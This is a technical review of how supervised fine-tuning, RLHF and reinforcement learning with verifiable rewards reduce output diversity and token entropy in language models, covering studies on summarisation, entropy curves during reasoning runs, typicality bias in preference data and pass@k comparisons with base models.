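Kirk and colleagues studied how each stage of the RLHF pipeline affects a model's performance on unfamiliar inputs and the diversity of its output. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT on about 120,000 posts with summaries, then by PPO against a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. PPO used a KL penalty relative to the SFT model, with β = 0.05. They repeated the experiment on OPT, an older open model family, at five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. To measure diversity, they sampled 16 responses at temperature 1 for each of 500 inputs.

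RLHF improved summary quality on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and per-input diversity fell sharply. The LLaMA results appear only as charts, but the OPT figures for the largest model are:

| OPT 6.7B | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Per input: EAD | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Per input: embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Per input: NLI | 0.06 | −1.54 |
| Across inputs: EAD | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Across inputs: embedding distance | 0.73 | 0.73 |
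| Across inputs: NLI | 0.32 | 0.32 |

An EAD of 0.07 is almost exactly what 16 copies of one summary would score, so this model was producing nearly the same text every time, not just writing in the same style. This result needs some caution because Kirk and colleagues tried only one learning rate for several of the larger OPT runs, but EAD was 0.16 or lower at every other model size too.

The across-input result is much weaker than Kirk and colleagues suggest. They describe it as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes a model's outputs more alike even across different prompts. In the smallest OPT model, the average of the three across-input diversity scores was 0.64 after SFT and 0.46 after RLHF. In the largest, where per-input collapse was worst, the average was 0.64 after both.

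The diversity results also come from a single task, summarisation. In initial tests on instruction-following models, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity, but they suspected that their measures, designed for outputs of about a sentence, did not work well on long responses. The summarisation result is good evidence that RLHF can greatly reduce per-input diversity, but it provides little evidence about how much diversity a chat model loses on long answers.

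Training included a KL penalty throughout, so the study also tested whether a stronger penalty would preserve more diversity. LLaMA 7B was trained with penalty coefficients β of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Raising the coefficient lowered per-input diversity and generally made the summaries worse.

This is the opposite of what would happen at the optimum, where the KL divergence cannot exceed the gain in mean reward divided by β, since otherwise the untouched SFT model would score higher on the objective. If training raised the mean reward by two units, the divergence over a whole summary could reach 200 nats at β = 0.01 but only 2 nats at β = 1.0. Always repeating one summary that the SFT model writes once in a million tries gives a divergence of about 14 nats. The objective therefore left far less room for collapse at β = 1.0, and the most likely explanation for the lower diversity is that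 PPO did not get close to the optimum. Kirk and colleagues offer no theoretical explanation. Four coefficients on one model and one task are too few to predict what happens elsewhere, but they show that a larger β does not always increase diversity.

### Measurements on more recent models

Yang and colleagues compared base and aligned versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 on tasks from exam questions to story writing. The aligned models' branching factors were typically two to five times lower. At the start of a response, the difference could reach a factor of ten, from 12 in the base model to 1.2 in the aligned model, equivalent to token entropies of about 2.5 and 0.18 nats. The branching factor also tends to decline over the course of a response in both base and aligned models, so they should be compared at the same position in the response.

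Decoding settings can hide most of this difference. The main results use temperature 1. In a separate test on science questions at temperature 0.6, Llama-3-70B had a branching factor of 1.31 and its aligned version 1.28. Someone who measures diversity only at a low temperature may miss most of the loss from alignment, because the sampler has already removed the base model's variety.

Karouzos and colleagues measured the diversity of content directly on 15 tasks, with 16 samples per prompt at temperature 0.6. Average embedding distance was 0.32 for the Olmo 3 base model, 0.12 for the reasoning version, Think, and 0.11 for the ordinary chat version, Instruct. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effectively distinct responses to 1.8. In creative writing it fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although a language model acting as judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than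 97% of the time.

Some of the diversity lost on tasks with checkable answers comes from removing errors, which the objective requires. To exclude this part, Karouzos and colleagues recalculated embedding distance using only correct responses. On mathematics, 57–64% of the fall in distance remained. On instructions with checkable formatting rules, 83% remained, but on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% did. Stories and answers to questions of values can't be filtered this way, so the raw figures for them mix the loss of bad responses with the loss of good ones.

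The loss of diversity is easiest to see in short answers. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for random character descriptions 10,000 times, and the name Astrid came up more than 10% of the time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which models returned the same option in over 94% of calls on prompts where every option should be equally likely. On some targets the favourite led by more than 14 nats, or odds of over a million to one, and doubling the temperature would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

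Clustering gives similar figures. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. After alignment, 40–79% of the questions produced answers that all fell into a single semantic cluster.

Most of these comparisons use the base model as the standard, which is convenient but not always right. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) instead compares models with a target distribution and finds that some are more diverse than the target, depending on the model and dataset. In those cases, a drop from the base model's diversity can be an improvement. The evidence also comes mainly from open models, because measuring branching factors requires token probabilities and comparing training stages requires intermediate checkpoints. Some of these models are several generations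 old.

### Supervised fine-tuning or preference training

Kirk and colleagues measured the change from SFT to RLHF but had no diversity figures for the base model, so their study can't show how much SFT had already removed. Two later papers can:

| Model | Measure | Change at SFT | Change at preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think (Karouzos and colleagues) | Embedding distance, points of base level | −62 | −4 (DPO) |
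| Olmo 3 Instruct (Karouzos and colleagues) | Same | −38 | −23 (DPO) |
| OLMo-2 7B (Yang and colleagues) | Branching factor | −42.3% | −20.5% (DPO) |
| OLMo-2 13B (Yang and colleagues) | Branching factor | −14.9% | −25.6% (DPO) |
| RLHFlow/OpenRLHF pipeline (Yang and colleagues) | Branching factor | 4.05 to 2.35 | 2.35 to 2.17 (DPO or PPO) |

SFT accounted for the larger share of the diversity loss in four of the five rows. The last row is the only direct comparison of SFT with RLHF, and in it PPO accounts for about a tenth of the fall in branching factor. SFT removed roughly 0.54 nats of entropy per token and PPO 0.08, although PPO's reduction still adds up to 24 nats over a 300-token story. Olmo 3 had a further reinforcement learning stage, with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, which added 4 points in Think and removed 5 in Instruct.

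Each stage's share of the loss varies so much that there is no general answer to which stage causes it. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* adds that SFT and reward-based tuning affect token-level diversity and output diversity differently, so the ranking of stages can depend on the measure even for a single model. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Liu found that SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it.

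Training data explains some of the disagreement. Think's SFT examples came from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's SFT started from the already narrowed Think checkpoint, used data from several sources, and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Kirk and colleagues' SFT data came from a large collection of Reddit posts, which probably explains why their SFT models remained so varied and RLHF had so much diversity left to remove. Karouzos and colleagues did not vary the number of teachers while holding everything else fixed, so this explanation is well supported but not proven.

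SFT may also reduce diversity by favouring a style of response that already varied little in the base model. Yang and colleagues generated responses with the Llama-3-70B base model, but used the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct to supply a word wherever the base model's prediction was uncertain. Most of the supplied words came early in the response, and they were enough to lower the base model's branching factor. On this account, the base model already has low-entropy continuations for text that opens like an assistant's reply, and alignment makes such openings far more common.

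The KL penalty in RLHF measures distance from the SFT model, which may have lost more than half of the base model's variety. Even a perfectly optimised run is anchored to that model, so raising β cannot restore any variety lost during SFT.

### Whether preference data favour typical text

Preference training could also lower diversity because of what people reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators systematically prefer familiar text. They call this typicality bias and explain it using findings from cognitive psychology. A reward model that fits these preferences accurately will learn the bias too.

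The effect on the optimum follows from a short calculation. Take the reference model's log-probability as a measure of how typical a response is, and write the learned reward as

R(y) = r(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r is the quality that annotators would reward if typicality played no part, and α is the extra reward for each nat of typicality. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

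π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r(y)/β)

With α above zero, the exponent on π_ref exceeds 1, so responses of equal quality no longer keep their reference odds. In the earlier four-answer example, the two right answers had odds of nine to one. If α equals β, the odds become 81 to one, and at β = 0.1 the entropy of the optimum falls from 0.33 nats to about 0.07. A smaller β makes this worse. As β goes to zero, the optimum with any positive bias approaches the single most typical of the best responses, whereas without the bias it approaches the reference model restricted to those responses. The policy can therefore lose most of its variety even when optimisation succeeds.

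An entropy bonus of weight η changes the exponent to (β + α)/(β + η). Setting η = α would therefore cancel the bias exactly, but it would also reduce the effect of differences in quality.

The direct evidence for typicality bias comes from preference datasets. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarises Zhang and colleagues' finding that annotators tend to favour the response a base model finds more likely, even when both responses are matched on correctness. Collecting more preferences of the same kind would not remove the effect. But matching on correctness does not control for clarity, tone and length, which can affect both likelihood and preference, so an estimate of α may include some ordinary judgements of quality. The optimum sharpens either way, but not all of the effect would then be bias.

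The claim in *Verbalized Sampling* that the bias plays a "central role" in mode collapse is more doubtful. Preference data can't explain diversity lost during SFT. Even if typicality bias caused all the diversity loss during DPO in Olmo 3, it would account for 4 points of the base model's diversity in Think and 23 in Instruct. Some of Instruct's preference pairs were also judged by a GPT model rather than people, so human annotators could be responsible for those only indirectly, if the judge shares their taste. OLMo-2 13B fits the claim better because it lost more diversity during DPO than during SFT.

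In Kirk and colleagues' sweep, raising β from 0.01 to 1.0 cuts α/β by a factor of 100, so the sharpening from typicality bias should have nearly disappeared at the high end. Instead, diversity fell as β rose. Typicality bias may have contributed to the loss at any one coefficient, but it cannot explain that trend.

Verbalized sampling, the remedy in the paper's title, prompts the model to write out several possible responses with their probabilities instead of giving just one. If this recovers variety, it shows that the model can still describe alternatives it rarely produces. That could be true whatever caused the narrowing, so recovering variety this way doesn't identify the cause.

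A better test would estimate α by regressing the reward model's scores on log π_ref across responses of similar length and independently judged quality. The trained policy's log-odds between two such responses should then be 1 + α/β times the reference model's. A ratio near that value would support typicality bias as the cause, while a much larger ratio would mean that training had sharpened the policy beyond the KL-regularised optimum.

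## Tracking entropy through a reasoning run

Studies of chat models mostly compare finished checkpoints. In a reasoning run with verifiable rewards, training already samples thousands of responses from the policy at every step, so plotting its entropy throughout the run takes almost no extra compute. A useful log includes mean token entropy on training prompts, the sampling temperature, response length and accuracy on held-out problems. Any of these can be misread, entropy most easily.

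### What to log, and how it can mislead

Entropy should be measured on responses the current policy has just generated, before any gradient step on them. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), a paper on training agents that use tools, measures it this way at every update. For such agents, the average should include only the tokens the policy generated, because the text a tool returns comes from outside the policy. Prompt tokens should also be excluded. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that a model's entropy on the tokens of a prompt has almost no correlation with its accuracy on that prompt.

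Average entropy can also change because the set of prompts changes. Many systems discard prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong, since these give no reward gradient. If the log covers only the remaining prompts, the easiest ones drop out as the model improves, and the average shifts even if entropy on every prompt stays the same. Measuring entropy on a fixed random set of training prompts avoids this.

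Temperature divides the logits, the raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. If the policy prefers one of two tokens by nine to one at temperature 1, the entropy of that choice is 0.33 nats. At temperature 0.6 it is 0.12. Two entropy curves are therefore comparable only if both runs computed entropy at the same temperature. Sampling temperature may also affect how training changes entropy. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) reports that correct and incorrect samples push entropy in opposite directions, and that these directions reverse between temperature ranges. Changing the temperature partway through a run could therefore change the entropy trend as well as the measured value.

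Temperature also affects measured accuracy. If the policy's most probable answer is already right, training can raise accuracy at temperature 1 just by making that answer more frequent. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, shows no gain in this case. Evaluating at both settings distinguishes this sharpening from newly solved problems.

The entropy and length curves have to be read together, because if mean token entropy halves while responses double in length, sequence entropy is unchanged. Longer responses may also contain more routine algebra, which lowers the mean without removing any real choices. The log should also include the share of responses truncated at the generation limit, because a verifier may score a sound but unfinished response as wrong. In *DAPO*, excluding truncated responses from the loss raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition,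 from 30% to 36%.

Training reward is not a reliable guide to held-out accuracy. *DAPO* reports little correlation between final training reward and validation accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about runs on one or a few GPUs, describes a run in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. But accuracy measured on a small test set is noisy. With one sample for each of 30 problems, the standard error from sampling alone can reach 9 percentage points. With 32 samples per problem, it is at most 1.6 points, although 30 problems are still too few to give much information about performance on other problems. Verma revised a ranking based on 36 samples after expanding the evaluation to 500.

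Logging the standard deviation of rewards within each group also helps, and Verma recommends checking it together with entropy and length. Once most groups are all correct or all wrong, the entropy curve may flatten because the policy has almost stopped learning, and the flat curve can look like stability.

### How early the entropy goes

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the broadest measurements, in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math families, on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. At each sampling stage they drew 8 responses for each of 512 prompts and discarded prompts whose responses were all correct or all wrong. They used the usual clipping range of 0.2 and set β to zero.

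Entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and then kept declining towards zero. Over about 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the average run's drop in entropy and 76% of its gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, the figures were 94% and 93%.

These percentages are shares of each run's total entropy loss, whether that total was 1 nat or 0.1, so they show when entropy fell but not by how much. The timing matters because an intervention at step 800 comes after nearly all of the loss has occurred.

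### Predicting accuracy from entropy

Cui and colleagues also plotted validation accuracy R against mean token entropy H and found that one curve described each run:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The coefficients a and b are fitted separately for each model and training set. Since exp(H) is the branching factor from the previous section, accuracy under this formula falls linearly as the branching factor rises. At zero entropy, exp(H) equals 1 and accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a.

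Suppose a run has an accuracy of 20% at an entropy of 0.5 nats and 38% at 0.1 nats. Fitting R = −a·exp(H) + b to these two points, where R is accuracy and H is entropy, gives a = 33.1 and b = 74.6 percentage points. The accuracy ceiling, reached at zero entropy, is therefore b − a = 41.5%. Reducing entropy from 0.1 nats to zero would add only 3.5 points.

To test how well the formula predicts, Cui and colleagues fitted it to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 runs and used it to predict the next 200. The root-mean-square error over those 200 steps averaged 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. For the final step, the errors were 0.5 and 1.9 points. The fitted coefficients changed with the training data but barely with the reinforcement learning algorithm. Within the Qwen2.5 family they also varied smoothly with model size, so one could estimate a large model's ceiling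 from smaller models.

The forecast is useful but easier than it sounds. The 36 steps were 15% of the run, equivalent to step 360 of a 2,400-step run. If the Qwen runs followed the average timing, more than three quarters of the accuracy gain had already happened by then. In a run that gains 30 points, at most about 7 would be left to predict.

A good fit also doesn't establish that losing entropy causes the gain. Both quantities change quickly and then level off, so a smooth curve with two free coefficients can relate them even if a third factor drives both. The same paper has the best evidence that a given loss of entropy doesn't always bring the same gain. When Cui and colleagues restricted updates on a tiny share of tokens, accuracy was higher than in the baseline, and entropy stayed more than ten times higher than the baseline's plateau. Across these modified runs, they saw no relationship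 between entropy and performance. The ceiling b − a is therefore a forecast for an unmodified run on the same data, and changing the method can invalidate it.

Cui and colleagues warn that the relationship may not be universal, because researchers using other starting models or data not generated by the current policy have seen different entropy patterns.

### What changes the curve

Jin and colleagues trained one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, under many settings. They used GRPO without a KL penalty on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 256 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt, sampled at temperature 1. They then tested each resulting model on five mathematics benchmarks, one coding benchmark and one instruction-following benchmark, with 64 responses per question. Before training, the model's entropy on 1,000 random training prompts was 0.37 nats.

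| Setting | Final token entropy (nats) | Mean accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 20.4% |
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% |
| Two updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8% |
| Four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Upper clipping limit raised from 1.2 to 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| Lower clipping limit reduced from 0.8 to 0.72 | 0.016 | 43.9% |
| Lower clipping limit raised from 0.8 to 0.88 | 0.047 | 42.2% |
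| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% |

Entropy fell by about two thirds even with one update per batch, when clipping never acts, so a large fall does not require clipping. With several updates per batch, the clipping limits strongly affect entropy. Raising the upper limit lets unlikely tokens from successful responses gain more probability, and entropy ended above its starting value. Reducing the lower limit lets unlikely tokens from failed responses lose more probability, which made entropy fall slightly further.

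With more updates per batch, entropy fell faster under the default clipping limits and rose faster with the higher upper limit. Jin and colleagues attribute this to off-policy updates, which use responses from a slightly older version of the policy. But four updates per batch also means four times as many gradient steps on the same number of responses, so the experiment can't separate the effect of stale data from that of extra optimisation. Plotting entropy against both gradient steps and responses generated is useful when comparing such runs.

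Jin and colleagues grouped the training problems by similarity, built subsets from the largest groups, and compared them with random subsets of equal size. The less diverse subsets usually produced slightly lower entropy. With 2,538 problems, final entropy was 0.087 nats for the similar problems and 0.104 for the random ones, but with 5,031 problems the order reversed. Dataset size had a much larger effect. Training on only 616 problems gave 0.024 nats for similar problems and 0.029 for random ones, compared with 0.118 for the full set. If these runs were equally long, each of the 616 problems came up about 28 times as often as it would in the full set, so repetition is at least as plausible an explanation as low diversity.

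The accuracy column is hard to reconcile with the idea that accuracy simply rises as entropy falls. Across all 19 training methods and settings that Jin and colleagues compared in their main results, final entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.88 nats, while mean accuracy in mathematics stayed between 42.2% and 45.7%. They measured entropy at the last training step but accuracy at the checkpoint that scored best on AIME 2025, so the two figures may come from different points in a run. This mismatch weakens the comparison, but it is unlikely to hide a strong relationship across a sixtyfold range of entropy.

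A more direct test used an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its starting value. Entropy first dropped sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around 0.37 nats. Mean accuracy reached 45.4%, compared with 45.0% for ordinary GRPO with four updates. The difference is too small to show that maintaining entropy improves accuracy, but the result shows that this model could improve without a lasting loss of entropy.

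Jin and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy during training. If accuracy always rose as entropy fell, the correlation would be −1 on every benchmark. It was −0.89 for coding, but 0.42 on AIME 2024, close to zero on several other mathematics benchmarks and 0.63 for instruction following. They call every correlation except the one for coding relatively weak, although 0.63 is stronger than that suggests. When training a general-purpose model on mathematics, it is therefore useful to log accuracy on other tasks too, because entropy won't predict it reliably.

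Entropy tracked variety in wording more closely. On AIME 2024 problems, its average rank correlation with the share of distinct word sequences was 0.88.

### Runs in which entropy rises

Entropy can also rise, which can be a sign of healthy exploration or of a failing run. *DAPO* describes both cases. The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, so each token in a 10,000-token response has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response. Very long responses in the *DAPO* runs often contained gibberish and repeated words, which the loss penalised too weakly. Entropy and response length grew together in a way the developers considered unhealthy. Giving every token equal weight controlled this growth. It added only one point of accuracy on AIME but made training more stable.

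With that correction and a higher upper clipping limit, entropy rose slowly while accuracy improved, and the developers concluded that a slow rise helps. Their runs support this for one 32-billion-parameter model. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, a higher clipping limit also raised entropy, but the model was no more accurate than with the default settings.

A fixed entropy bonus can easily raise entropy too far, and a coefficient that works in one set-up is a poor guide to what will work in another. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.005 kept entropy stable, and 0.01 made it explode. Jin and colleagues found that 0.001 reduced the collapse, while 0.002 made entropy rise continuously late in training.

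In some runs, entropy swings between collapse and explosion. *SCOPE-RL* describes this oscillation and reports an irreversible loss of performance with it. In Verma's book, the search agent's entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the next two. A rise in entropy after a collapse is therefore not enough to show that a run has recovered.

### Longer runs and newer models

Experiments from 2026 track entropy for longer and on more varied models. *STARE* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 5,000 steps. Under its GRPO baseline, entropy fell almost to zero within the first 1,000 steps, and training reward rose quickly before levelling off. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, entropy declined gradually and was below 0.2 nats only by step 5,000, so a run of a few hundred steps could easily have looked stable.

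The starting model seems to matter in other studies too. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3 followed much the same course as Qwen2.5, while a distilled Llama model did not. With InternLM, ordinary GRPO also produced large fluctuations in the gradient late in training. In *Rewarding the Rare* (2026), entropy declined under GRPO in Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3, so the decline is at least not limited to one model family. The largest models tested in *STARE* and in Cui and colleagues' study had 32 billion parameters, so the curve for much larger models remains uncertain.

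*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared GRPO, DAPO and two related algorithms and found that runs with steadier entropy did better on a test of agents that use everyday apps. It also reports that the total entropy accumulated up to a checkpoint correlates with test accuracy. That total can only grow during a run, and accuracy usually grows too, so the two would correlate within a run even if entropy had no influence on accuracy. Comparing different runs at the same step is more informative.

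In the same work, fixing numerical problems alone was enough to reach 79% on the standard version of the agent test. Numerical errors are worth ruling out before changing the algorithm, because sampling and training often use different software, which can assign different probabilities to the same token. Comparing the two sets of log-probabilities on a fresh batch, before any update, would reveal a mismatch.

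Even when measured correctly, final entropy doesn't reliably rank methods by performance. Among the 8-billion-parameter agents in *Don't Mask the Environment*, the method with the second-highest final entropy solved 22 tasks, while one that used the same initial fine-tuning but ordinary GRPO solved 24.

### Telling a normal fall, a collapse and an explosion apart

No single entropy threshold works for every model, since starting values and response lengths differ. The other curves and the text itself have to supply the context:

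| | Normal early fall | Collapse | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Falls quickly, then levels off well above zero | Keeps falling to a few percent of its starting value | Rises past its starting value and keeps accelerating |
| Held-out accuracy | Still improving as entropy levels off | Flat, even if training reward still rises | Falls or swings widely |
| Response length | Stable or growing slowly | Can do anything | Often grows until many responses hit the limit |
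| Sampled responses | Vary in their steps | Nearly identical for many prompts | Gibberish and repetition |

During the first 100 or 200 steps, a normal fall in entropy can look the same as the start of a collapse, because accuracy rises in both. Saving checkpoints often during this period makes it possible to go back if entropy doesn't level off. *DAPO* notes that response length can stagnate or shrink for long periods of a healthy run, so a fall in length alone is weak evidence of trouble.

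For rewards of 0 or 1, a more exact reference point is the earlier estimate of the optimum's sequence entropy at small β, which is the average of −log π_ref(y) over correct reference responses, minus log(1/p). A run with β = 0 can also be compared with this estimate, although its objective does not have that entropy as a target.

With a pass rate of 20% and responses of 1,000 tokens, subtracting log(1/p) removes only 1.6 nats from the whole response, or 0.0016 nats per token. Jin and colleagues' run with four updates ended at a token entropy of 0.018 nats. For the optimum to have an entropy that low, the reference model's correct responses would need an average −log π_ref of only about 0.02 nats per token, compared with 0.37 across all its responses. Its correct responses were more predictable than its wrong ones, but they would have to be extremely predictable to explain the whole fall in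 entropy. Scoring a few hundred correct reference responses would show whether they are that predictable in any particular run.

Long responses can differ in wording even when token entropy is this low. The quickest way to see whether they differ in more than wording is to read several responses to the same prompt.

When entropy rises, accuracy and the responses themselves matter more than how fast it rises. If held-out accuracy improves and long responses remain coherent, there is little reason to push entropy back down. If accuracy falls while truncated responses become more common, the run needs to stop, and the first settings to check are the weighting of long responses and the size of any entropy bonus.

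## Checking whether lost entropy means lost solutions

An entropy curve can show that a policy has narrowed, but not what it has stopped producing. If M is the method a response uses, sequence entropy splits into two parts:

H(π) = H(M) + E[ H(y | M) ]

H(M) is the uncertainty about the method. The other term is the uncertainty that remains once the method is known, which is mostly about wording. Suppose a policy has 100 nats of sequence entropy and uses four methods equally often, so that H(M) is log 4, or 1.39 nats. If the policy drops three of the methods and words its responses as freely as before, entropy falls by only about 1%, which is too little to notice on a plot. Halving the entropy from wording removes about 49 nats without reducing what the model can solve. Removing wrong answers, which the objective rewards, also lowers entropy.

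Two other measurements distinguish these cases. Pass@k at large k shows whether the model can still find any correct answer to a problem. Solution coverage is the share of a problem's valid solutions that appear in a fixed number of samples.

| Pass@k at large k | Solution coverage | Likely explanation for the lost entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | Wrong answers or idle wording have gone |
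| Holds | Falls | Methods have gone from problems the model still solves |
| Falls | Falls | The model no longer solves some problems at all |

Coverage needs a complete list of valid solutions, which almost never exists, so most of the evidence comes from pass@k.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained by RLVR with their base models. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, on six benchmarks ranging from school problems (GSM8K) to AIME 2024. They drew up to 1,024 responses per problem at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95.

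The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models did better once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Results on coding and visual reasoning followed similar curves.

The models also solved mostly the same problems before and after training. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. On part of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

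The most informative experiment followed a single run. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty on 2,000 competition problems, and held out 821 more:

| Step | Training pass@1 | Training pass@256 | Held-out pass@1 | Held-out pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
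| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the held-out gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 had barely moved. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4 points.

Pass@256 also fell on the training problems, which would not happen at the optimum of the objective, with or without the KL penalty. With the penalty and rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal policy makes every correct response at least as probable as it was in the reference model, so pass@k cannot fall at any k. Without the penalty, the best possible policy solves every training problem every time. The drop must therefore come from the sampling, the update rule or the limits of the network.

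The claim that base models "consistently" do better than RL-trained models at large k is too strong, even on the paper's own figures. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, which used the step-150 model for GRPO, held-out pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the six scored slightly above the base model's 69.1%. All six scored above the base model on MATH500. Differences of less than a point on 821 problems are too small to show which model is better. A safer reading is that short training leaves large-k performance roughly unchanged and longer training of this kind lowers it.

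Low entropy explains only part of the trained model's pass@k deficit. Yue and colleagues raised the model's sampling temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's. On AMC23, another competition set, they raised it from 0.6 to 0.9, which roughly doubled entropy, from 0.22 to 0.47 nats. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A higher temperature spreads probability over outputs that are already fairly likely under the trained policy, and these may not include solutions that training made very unlikely.

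A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 didn't help either. Pass@1 was similar and pass@128 was much lower. Drawing 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 raised pass@128, but that run stopped after 220 steps, before it had converged, so shorter training may explain some of the difference. By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate the stronger model's reasoning) beat its base model at every k shown.

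### Lucky answers

A verifier that checks only the final answer also accepts correct answers reached by bad reasoning, and a large k makes this more likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the correct one.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to grade the chains and checked its reliability by hand. On this measure, DAPO's 32B model scored higher than its Qwen2.5 base at every k up to 1,024.

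They also explain why a reward for answers can improve reasoning. Let s be the share of responses with sound reasoning, and let a and b be the chances of a right answer with sound and unsound reasoning. In a large group, GRPO gives sound responses an average advantage of

(1 − s)(a − b) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. With s = 0.2, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, this comes to +1.46, against −0.36 for unsound responses. An individual lucky response still gets a positive advantage, but unsound reasoning loses on average.

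The theorem doesn't by itself explain why pass@k falls. If s rises while a and b stay fixed, right answers become more common and ordinary pass@k rises. Pass@k can fall while reasoning improves only if training also makes lucky right answers rarer on problems where the model seldom produces sound reasoning. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't show that it happens.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read every chain of thought that led to a right answer on the hardest GSM8K problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The two models' curves still crossed in programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes a full set of tests.

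These manual checks are small, and the automatic judge can also make mistakes. A problem counts as solved if the judge accepts even one answer by mistake. If the base model reaches the right answer by luck 100 times and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of those attempts, the problem will almost certainly count as solved. Such errors favour the base model, so they can't explain the trained model's lead, but the judge could produce that lead by wrongly rejecting the base model's terser reasoning. Luck probably accounts for much of the base model's advantage on AIME, but the programming results suggest that it doesn't explain the whole effect.

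### Problems only the trained model solves

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls at large k but argue that the model may still have gained new abilities. If a model solves a problem in 1/8 of attempts on average, its pass@256 on that problem is already 1 to fourteen decimal places. They argue that once a model solves a problem in one of 8 training samples, further updates on it can't raise pass@256 but continue to concentrate probability. Average pass@256 can then fall even while the model learns to solve new problems.

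One success in 8 samples is weaker evidence of saturation than they suggest. A problem with a per-sample success rate of p = 0.01 produces exactly one success in 8 about 7% of the time, and its pass@256 is 92%. At p = 0.001, pass@256 is only 23%, so some of the updates they call overtraining can still help.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 epochs. From epoch 5 to epoch 20, pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model began solving some problems early in training that the base model had failed in 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number.

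Chance could produce some of these new solutions. If the base model solves a problem once in 500 tries on average, it has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 samples without any training. A second batch of samples from the base model would show how many problems seem newly solved by chance. The intervention by Yuan and colleagues is better evidence because it concerns averages. When they updated only on problems with no success in 8 samples, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Updating on problems with more successes progressively lowered it.

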